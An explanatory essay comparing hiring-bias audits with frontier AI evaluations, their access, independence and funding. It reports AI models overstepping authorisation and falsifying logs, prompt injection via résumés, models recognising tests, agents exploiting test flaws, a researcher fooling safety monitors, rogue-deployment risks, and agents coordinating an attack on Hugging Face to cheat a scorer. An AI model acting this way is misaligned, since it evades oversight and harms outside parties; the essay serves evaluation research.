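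Ability tests wouldn't predict the unapproved letters either, because almost any model that can do this job can also send an email and write a false line in a log. The chain needs to know whether the model tends to do such things. Developers have some evidence on this. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around a safeguard or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish the user's task, much as the supermarket's agent was trying to clear a queue.

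Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If the supermarket's agent produced 12,000 responses and each carried a risk of exactly 0.01%, the chance of at least one such incident would be

1 − 0.9999^12,000 ≈ 70%

The true risk could be much lower or higher, since Anthropic's staff use the model for different work. OpenAI got a far larger figure from a staged test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The companies tested different models, but the choice of situations probably also affects the figures, because OpenAI picked tasks that make overstepping more likely, while Anthropic counted ordinary work.

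### Five points of comparison

| | Accountability audit of the hiring agent | Frontier evaluation of the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit examined | One use: this agent, with the chain's instructions and applicants | The model, with whatever tools bring out its best performance |
| Quantity | A difference between groups | The most the model can do |
| Source of the standard | Discrimination law | A threshold in the developer's safety policy |
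| Timing | Mostly once the agent is in use | Mostly before the developer releases the model |
| Sample | Applicants, or matched pairs of invented ones | Tasks, with several runs of each |

The two traditions differ less in the unit they examine than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues audited fourteen language models by sending them matched applicants with the same instructions. On the evaluators' side, Brundage and colleagues, who want audits of whole companies, warn against *abstraction errors*, in which someone tests one component and treats the result as a verdict on the entire system. An auditor who tested only the agent's ranking, and not the approval step, would make the same mistake.

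The standards differ more clearly. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold called CB-2, which a model reaches when it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic both defined that threshold and judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it. The supermarket can't write its own definition of discrimination, and rejected applicants can sue it. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large US employers use, must face class-action claims of bias against Black, female and older applicants.

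Both kinds of result go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and that each audit should state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. A bias audit of the hiring agent would need such a condition, because the chain might replace the underlying model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white applicants in Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear difference. An employer that switched between these OpenAI models in that order would have needed a new audit each time.

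The sample size needed depends on what is being measured. One success shows that a model can break into a test network, but one woman's rejection doesn't show how the agent treats women in general, so an auditor has to estimate a rate from many decisions. Tests of a model's tendencies also measure a rate. An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Statistically, a test for unapproved letters is more like a bias audit than a test of whether a model can break into a network. The sharpest difference in method is between tests of ability and tests of behaviour, and evaluators run both.

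### Testing the model and testing its use

Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), argues that testing a foundation model can't guarantee the safety of the products that companies build on it. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), she said that safety "is very specific to who's using the model" and to how and where they use it. She compared this to speed limits, which are lower outside a school than on a highway.

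Knight was asked whether lawmakers should require models to reach a set score, and she thought the available tests too unreliable for that. She wasn't dismissing tests of models. By then she worked at Scale AI, which publishes such tests and ranks models on them. She wanted people to monitor agents' actions, try agents first in a closed environment and set limits beyond which a person must step in. The supermarket could follow this advice by having a separate program compare each outgoing letter with the recruiter's approvals and stop the agent at the first mismatch.

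She also gave an example of behaviour that changes with the setting. A model that refuses a direct request for help with building a bomb might comply if it finds the request on a web page while working as an agent. AI agents used in hiring are vulnerable to the same attack, known as *prompt injection*, because an applicant can hide instructions to the agent in a résumé.

Here a test of the model does help the employer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If 200 applicants hid instructions as effective as those in OpenAI's tests, about eight would succeed at the lower resistance rate and fewer than one at the higher. The result applies fairly well to hiring because the hidden text reaches the agent in much the same way in both settings.

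Fairness carries over less well. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that researchers still know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness in later uses, and that deployers are better placed to address harms in a particular setting. Morla and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions to avoid bias reduced differences between groups in a simplified hiring test, but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. So Knight is right about the ranking and partly right about the agent's honesty. A model that often oversteps in a developer's tests should worry the supermarket, but a good record in those tests doesn't show that it will respect this particular approval step.

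### Whether the test measures what it claims to

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Auditors and evaluators both struggle with it because they can't directly observe "fairness" or "dangerous autonomy". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is therefore a problem of social-science measurement. Political scientists have long faced the same difficulty with concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy.

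Wallach and colleagues separate four levels that AI researchers tend to run together. Applied to the hiring agent, they might look like this:

| Level | Fair ranking | Staying within its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: all that people mean by the term | Treating applicants fairly | Doing only what the chain allows |
| Systematised concept: the exact definition | Applications that differ only in the name get the same score | The agent sends no rejection without approval, and its log is true |
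| Instrument: the means of measuring | 2,000 matched pairs of applications | 500 trial rounds in which the recruiter stops answering |
| Measurement: the result | The average difference in score | The share of rounds with an unapproved letter or a false entry |

Stating the definition separately lets people without technical training dispute it. A woman with a career break could object that the definition of fair ranking ignores the break that hurt her chances. She would be right in the invented case, because the agent would pass the matched-pair test while inviting far fewer women, and the auditor would need the chain's records to see the gap. The recruiter might object that she approved some letters only because the agent's summary of the application was misleading.

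Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to question a measurement. One is to ask whether the result reflects something other than what it is meant to measure. They note that scores on some mathematics tests correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data. A test of the approval step could mislead in the same way if a weak model stays within its authority only because it can't find a way around the rule. Another is to check whether the measurement predicts anything outside the test, such as complaints from real applicants. A third is to consider the consequences of the measurement itself. For instance, when an auditor chooses which groups to compare, the others get lower priority.

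One objection is that evaluating AI isn't social science. The reply, that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, fits hiring very well. It fits computer security less well, since an attack on a test network either works or fails. But evaluators need the same kind of argument when they infer from a successful attack that the model could cause severe harm.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, notes that many audits report which groups a model associates with which occupations without showing that these associations change any decision. An evaluator makes a similar leap by inferring from a model's answers on a written biology exam that it could help make a weapon.

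### Models that recognise the test

Evaluators worry that a model will behave better when it detects a test, and auditors now have the same problem. In one experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, researchers gave five models the same application under four names, each associated with a different racial group, and asked for a ranking. The models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards to say in their own words what such requests were for, the models answered 89% of the time that they were tests of fairness or bias.

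That isn't enough to show that a model is hiding a preference, because the models also gave equal ranks when the four candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Identical applications deserve equal ranks, so we can't tell from the ties whether the models have a preference. The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, with each racial group appearing equally often at each level. The models then seldom mentioned fairness, and across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The clearest effect came from the order of the list, with candidates who came first gaining about a tenth of a place. That was roughly twice the largest effect of race, though the data couldn't establish that the two effects differed.

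Recognition is hard to measure. When the same researchers offered the models a list of possible purposes, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised requests, and for 74% of similar requests that involved no difference between groups. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found a comparable problem in frontier evaluation. Measuring how well a model tells tests from real use requires examples of real use, and the choice of model that produced those examples could change which model ranked as most aware.

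Researchers also disagree about whether awareness of being tested explains much. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested. "Bias" there meant that the model's own values shaped its answers, so the result may not apply to differences between groups of people. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that measured gender bias is fragile, but offered a simpler explanation: many typical bias tests appear in models' training data and differ from ordinary text, so a model could respond differently to them without being aware of the test. Under either explanation, the supermarket's auditor should use realistic applications.

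### What each group could borrow

Auditors can test their methods by planting a known difference between groups and checking whether they find it, just as evaluators can test theirs on a model known to have an ability. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* did this in its rankings. Its method recovered a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't reliably detect one of 0.10, so when it finds no difference, a small one may still exist.

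Both methods can mistake noise for a real result. Morla and colleagues found this mistake in their own first draft. They had compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random results is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, even if the model treats every group the same. Capability evaluators run a similar risk when they try several ways of prompting a model and report the best score. If six prompts are equally good, the best score is still expected to beat the average by about 1.3 standard deviations of the noise. METR guards against this by using a separate set of test tasks.

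The supermarket could also combine the two approaches in one test. It would run the agent in a closed copy of its system, stop the recruiter's approvals partway through and vary the applicants' names between otherwise identical rounds. The test would show whether the agent oversteps and whether it does so more often for one group. The number of rounds needed for each group, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference, is roughly

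n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of overstepping for the two groups. If the agent oversteps in 5% of rounds for one group and 10% for the other, the chain needs about 430 rounds for each. At rates of 0.01% and 0.02% it needs about 235,000, so the test is practical only if the staged situation makes overstepping fairly common.

Existing work comes close to such a test. Morla and colleagues told models to act as agents in hiring, lending and medical triage, and in one condition let them ask for more information about a person. But each test was a single request to a model without working tools, which they plan to add. After correcting their method, they found only small differences between groups in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest.

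An auditor could learn to stage the missing approval, and an evaluator could learn to vary the names. It would be harder for the auditor to learn how to get a model to show its full ability in a cyberattack, or for the evaluator to learn which differences the law allows. The hiring example therefore gives some support to the view that auditors and evaluators do different jobs, and rather more to the view that they could share many methods.

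### Bias and capability in system cards

A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, and it can include both kinds of test. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. According to the table of contents, the sections on catastrophic risk and cyberattacks take up about 45 pages, and the section on bias and integrity takes up about seven. Page counts are a crude measure, but the sections also differ in content. The bias section covers political even-handedness, a question-answering benchmark about stereotypes, and election integrity.

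An employer could misread the word "bias" there. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training and testing Claude for bias in terms of political even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views with equal depth and quality. The stereotype benchmark is closer to the supermarket's concern, but it grades answers to questions. Morla and colleagues warn that a model can answer such questions even-handedly and still treat groups differently when it makes decisions.

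Anthropic ran most of the tests in the card itself. It also hired outside evaluators and used their results in judging what it calls systemic risks. The card's summary names METR, whose results on the model's ability to speed up AI research agreed with Anthropic's own assessment. The summary also reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. It doesn't mention any outside evaluators in its account of the bias tests.

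OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra opens with the seven points the company considers most important about the model's safety, and none concerns differences between groups of people. One is that, in tests in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, gain excessive access or get around controls. OpenAI later added a caution that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting.

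The supermarket would therefore learn more from these documents about its second problem than about its first. Anthropic warns in its card that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. To find out whether its agent ranks men and women equally, the supermarket would have to run its own test or hire an auditor. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* recommends that developers study how their choices affect fairness and disclose which companies they supply, or at least reveal enough for outside researchers to investigate.

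## Who commissions the work, what access it gets and what follows

If the supermarket hired an auditor, it would choose what the auditor examined and would probably decide who could read the report. An outsider who tested the hiring agent uninvited could publish anything, but would see only what an applicant sees. Evaluators of frontier models often get access by agreement with the developer and take no fee.

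### Testing without permission

Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need any company's permission for "Gender Shades", because anyone could buy access to the products. They shared the results with the companies before publishing, much as security researchers warn a software maker about a flaw.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then checked whether the publicity had changed anything. In August 2018 they ran the same parliamentary portraits through the latest products from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-recognition company, neither of which "Gender Shades" had covered. The table shows the share of people whose sex each product got wrong.

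| Product | Named in "Gender Shades" | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the original audit, "Gender Shades", released new versions of their products within seven months. The products improved most on darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results in that audit.

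This is good evidence that public naming works, but it isn't an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products might also have improved from an even worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't pick the named companies at random, and those companies might have been about to release better versions anyway. But Amazon and Kairos could read the same paper, so if information alone were enough to prompt a fix, they should have done about as well as the companies that had to answer journalists' questions. With only five companies, the comparison supports the claim that naming helped but doesn't measure how much.

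Raji and Buolamwini also used the same portraits both times, so a company could have tuned its product to photographs like these. They couldn't rule this out because they couldn't see how the companies had trained the new versions.

### A paying client

HireVue, which sells candidate-screening software, hired ORCAA to audit its ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. ORCAA did the work in April and May 2020 and summarised it that December in the eight-page *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). Candidates answered interview questions on a webcam and played psychometric games, which are meant to measure mental traits. Software turned the results into scores for eight qualities, such as adaptability and dependability, and ranked the candidates. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

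ORCAA set out the audit's limits on the first two pages. It hadn't looked at HireVue's custom assessments, which predict things like a new employee's sales. HireVue chose which use to audit, although ORCAA encouraged it to pick a challenging one. The chosen use wasn't necessarily typical of HireVue's business.

To assess accuracy, ORCAA also checked whether the software gave candidates the scores that trained human reviewers or the psychometric tests would have given them, and concluded that it did. It didn't check whether people with high scores went on to do the job well. Sloane and colleagues criticise audits of hiring software for leaving out this kind of question. Software can copy reviewers perfectly even if the reviewers' idea of adaptability has little to do with the work.

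Most of the audit consisted of ORCAA's usual interviews about how a system could fail and for whom. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's teams, a HireVue client, a researcher on AI fairness and organisations representing neuro-atypical and minority candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then used an Ethical Matrix to decide which concerns were most urgent, and HireVue listed what it would do about them.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and that it had found no operational risks for clients. It also called score gaps between demographic groups a key fairness risk, and said that HireVue kept every assessment within the main legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. HireVue did this with its own tests, and refused to release an assessment that failed both a version of the four-fifths rule and a significance test. If the evidence was partial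 or inconclusive, HireVue advised clients not to reject anyone based on the score.

One finding depended on data that no outsider could have obtained. HireVue's software sent about 5% of videos to a human to score, for example because the candidate was inaudible. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap in human review. ORCAA didn't report whether those candidates then scored better or worse than a human would have scored them, which would matter more to a rejected candidate than the rate of human review.

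ORCAA listed twenty steps for dealing with the concerns. HireVue had taken or begun six of them before the audit, including gradually removing facial movements and other visual data from its models. It had completed four since, such as showing candidates how the games work, and the other ten were in progress or planned. ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of this progress and said it hadn't checked it independently. The audit probably led to some improvements, but not to the removal of visual data, the change that most directly addressed complaints about judging people by their faces.

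HireVue put the audit document on its website and announced the result in January 2021, quoting the phrase "work as advertised" but giving the audit's narrow scope less prominence. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected, in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021), that an audit of one use couldn't support a claim about HireVue's assessments in general. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that people had accused HireVue of using the audit for publicity.

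ORCAA's wording made this easier. The document ends by calling the voluntary audit evidence that HireVue cares about fairness, which is a judgement about the client's motives. ORCAA was honest about what it had and hadn't checked, but HireVue chose which sentence most people would see.

### Two meanings of "third-party"

Under the Algorithmic Justice League's (AJL) definitions, ORCAA's work for HireVue was second-party because ORCAA was a contractor, while "Actionable Auditing" was third-party because Raji and Buolamwini had no obligations to the companies. People who write about frontier AI use "third-party" much more loosely. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party assessments" for tests that the company invites outside experts to run.

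METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the definitions differ. METR called it an independent external evaluation and disclosed at the top of its post that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. AJL wouldn't count this as third-party work, because an evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish has an obligation to it.

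METR isn't quite a contractor either, because it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though companies give it free access to their models. Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, is a closer match to ORCAA. Anthropic has chosen Faculty as an embedded evaluator and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, will pay for that work directly. Faculty and ORCAA therefore have the same relationship with their clients, which AJL would call second-party and many people in frontier AI would call third-party.

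A description of an audit or evaluation is more informative if it includes who paid, what the outsider promised to keep secret and who decided what the public could read. ORCAA's client paid for its audit. METR took no fee from OpenAI but needed the company's approval to publish. Raji and Buolamwini had none of these constraints, but they also lacked the access that comes with them.

### The Frontier Risk Report

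In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because such agents can do harm without reaching a customer, METR needed to see models and records that the companies don't release.

The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. They also gave METR information about how staff used the agents, what the monitoring systems had caught, and incidents the companies hadn't made public. Each company gave METR enough detail about its best model's design to establish that the model couldn't do long reasoning without writing it down. The companies also said they hadn't deliberately trained the written reasoning to look legible. METR could test some of this but relied on the companies for the statements about training, as ORCAA had relied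 on HireVue.

One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do their hard thinking in writing.

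METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR and the companies negotiated the terms in advance, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public version. Companies probably wouldn't have agreed to much less control, because the evidence included secrets about their best models. But approving the evidence gives a company some influence over how convincing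 the conclusion looks, even if it can't change the conclusion.

There is little public evidence of what the four companies changed as a result. OpenAI did, however, give METR updated answers to the project's questionnaire when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a month later. METR thinks assessing a whole company at intervals is a more promising way to find misaligned behaviour than assessing a single model at its release.

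### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could cheat it.

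Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After they asked questions about the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received the most complete set of transcripts on the last visit. The team took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

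OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators didn't cover earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI had investigated the attack, or what it planned to do about it. They also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased others for publication. They stated that OpenAI hadn't redacted anything else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

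The team had over a thousand full transcripts, but some of the agents' messages were missing from the data. The transcripts were also so long that the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that these analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

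OpenAI announced several changes after the attack. Those planned in its technical report include stronger network protections across its research systems, tighter confinement of agents, regular automated security tests and closer monitoring. Because OpenAI had excluded its plans from the inquiry, the METR team couldn't tell the public whether these changes were likely to work.

METR later proposed that independent investigations should cover what this one had left out. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether a developer's fixes would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

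### The case for deeper access

Outsiders who can only send a system inputs and read its outputs have *black-box* access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this isn't enough, and distinguish two kinds of deeper access.

With **white-box** access, an evaluator can inspect a model's internal numbers and calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output. Using these calculations to find an input that breaks the model's safeguards is much easier than trying one wording after another. The evaluator can also look for signs of hidden reasoning and train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

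With **outside-the-box** access, an evaluator sees information about the model, such as its training data, its code and the developer's own test results, which helps the evaluator decide where to look. Casper and colleagues also want every audit to state what access the auditors had, since a clean result from a black-box test means less than one from a white-box test.

Companies reply that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) accept that outside evaluators need to go beyond black-box methods, and propose safeguards that would let them work remotely while protecting both sides' data. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer that saw an evaluator's private test questions could compromise the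 test. For instance, training a model on the questions would raise its score without making it safer.

Apollo Research went further in September 2026 with its case for embedded evaluators, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A test of the finished model comes too late to catch dangerous behaviour that arises in training or internal use.
2. An outsider therefore has to examine training and internal use as they happen.
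3. A developer can't easily prove to the public that its training was safe, because the proof would reveal its methods. An outsider can inspect the evidence and publish only the conclusion.

Apollo Research argues that tests of final models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack because it arose so early in development. This is mostly right. A few weeks before the attack, METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several models that OpenAI ran in ExploitGym. METR detected the tendency to cheat that led to the attack, but didn't warn that hundreds of agents would cooperate.

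The third step requires the public to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence, and that trust depends on the outside evaluator's independence. Apollo Research argues that outside teams could also build expertise in detecting scheming by working with several developers, though only if such reviews became normal practice. An evaluator that worked with several developers could more easily risk losing one of them.

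### What has come of the promises

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks on independent reviews who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

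By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, a research organisation that will examine OpenAI's tests; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

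| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings. |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish. |
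| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to. |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models. |
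| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the original promise. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. But METR's October assessment omits evidence at Anthropic's request, and readers who know this may still be unable to judge how strong that evidence was.

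OpenAI says the assessors get some of the same internal resources its researchers use, including source code and training data, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, for example, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones makes a similar complaint and adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams. (It also discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.)

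Apollo's terms show how such an agreement can protect both sides. OpenAI may remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An employee could still tell Apollo something important that never reaches the public, but readers would at least learn that the conclusions had a gap. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also have sections on waiting periods, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, which cover some of the safeguards Brundage and colleagues had asked for.

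Commercial ties are a separate problem. Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture's Faculty is a poor choice, however good its staff are. Anthropic's reply is in effect that arrangements are still developing, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

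### Can an evaluator criticise its host?

In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR says that it depends on good working relationships with companies and knew its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but that it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI's feedback also led METR to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

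When a company decides whether to let evaluators in, even honest evaluators have an incentive to soften their criticism. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company expects $5 million worth of goodwill from admitting evaluators, and sees a one-in-four chance of a critical report that would cost it $40 million in lost business. The expected cost is $10 million, so the company refuses. If it can rely on the evaluators to soften their criticism so that a critical report would cost only $16 million, the expected cost falls to $4 million and the company agrees. If refusing would itself cost the company $6 million, it is better off admitting the candid evaluators, because refusing then costs $11 million, including the lost goodwill, compared with an expected $10 million for letting them in.

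Evaluators who depend on an invitation face pressure to be gentle unless companies have something to lose by refusing them. One person told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of Sloane and colleagues' critique of hiring audits, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

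Employees also face pressure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs are likely to tell evaluators less, and employee-level access is much less useful if employees won't talk.

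METR has still published findings that embarrassed its hosts. It reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in tests. So an invited evaluator can name a company and report bad behaviour. The Hugging Face case is a weak test, though, because OpenAI could hardly have kept an attack on an outside company quiet. A harder test would be a serious problem that nobody outside the developer knew about, in a report that the developer could have redacted.

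An invited evaluator also can't test companies that haven't agreed to take part, as Raji and Buolamwini did with Amazon and Kairos. METR's Frontier Risk Report covers four companies that cooperated. A developer that declines to take part avoids criticism of its internal models, and the public may wrongly conclude that the companies whose problems were published are the worst.

### Can an outsider see enough?

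An outsider can often see enough of a product already on sale to show that something is wrong. Raji and Buolamwini needed only the portraits and paid access to five products. They couldn't find the cause, but the companies could, and all three named companies released better versions.

Outsiders can test almost nothing about a model that its developer uses only internally. Testing through a public website would not have revealed the agents' message board at OpenAI. Some facts about discrimination are also hidden from outsiders. HireVue's rejected candidates couldn't have discovered that its software sent minority candidates to human reviewers more often, because each candidate saw only their own application.

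Even with access, an evaluator may not see enough. METR's team at OpenAI depended on datasets OpenAI had compiled, and it discovered gaps only because it knew what to ask for. ORCAA had access to HireVue's staff and documents but took the company's word that it had made the promised changes. ORCAA could have checked at least some of them by taking the assessment itself, as an uninvited auditor would have had to do.

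## Who funds the two traditions

Both traditions include donor-funded and commercial organisations. Among bias auditors, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) raises money from donors and ORCAA sells its services. Among dangerous-capability evaluators, METR raises money from donors, while Apollo Research became a company in 2026, partly so that it could sell products.

People who blame money for the gap between auditors and evaluators, as Gebru does when she criticises effective altruism, tend to combine three claims:

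- Different funders pay for the two kinds of work.
- Funders decide what the researchers study.
- Funders caused the separation.

The claims need different evidence, and grant records are much better at answering some of them than others.

### Grants and fees for auditors

The Ford Foundation approved $570,000 for AJL in May 2021, to run until March 2026. This was core support, which a group can spend on its general work instead of on a named project. It came to only about $114,000 a year, but Ford approved another $1,330,000 over three years in August 2023, long before the first grant ran out. In October 2025 it approved a further $710,144, to last until August 2027.

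AJL receives grants through *fiscal sponsors*, nonprofits that handle money for smaller projects. Ford has paid YarnLabs, the New Venture Fund, Code for Science and Society and Allied Media Projects on AJL's behalf. The latest grant coincided with AJL's latest change of sponsor and was for an odd sum, $710,144, so some of it could be an unspent balance from the 2023 grant.

The Heising-Simons Foundation gave AJL $400,000 in flexible support in 2023. The MacArthur Foundation's *YarnLabs* page lists two smaller awards for particular projects. One paid for a study of how to build image datasets, and the other helped AJL's team attend the 2020 Sundance Film Festival for the premiere of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about its work. The MacArthur Foundation later gave AJL flexible support too.

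These foundations mostly describe AJL as a campaign. Ford's grants are for research and for raising awareness of AI's harms through "creative science communication", and Heising-Simons wants AJL to lead a cultural movement through art, research, policy guidance and media work. Both a film and an audit such as "Gender Shades" fit that purpose.

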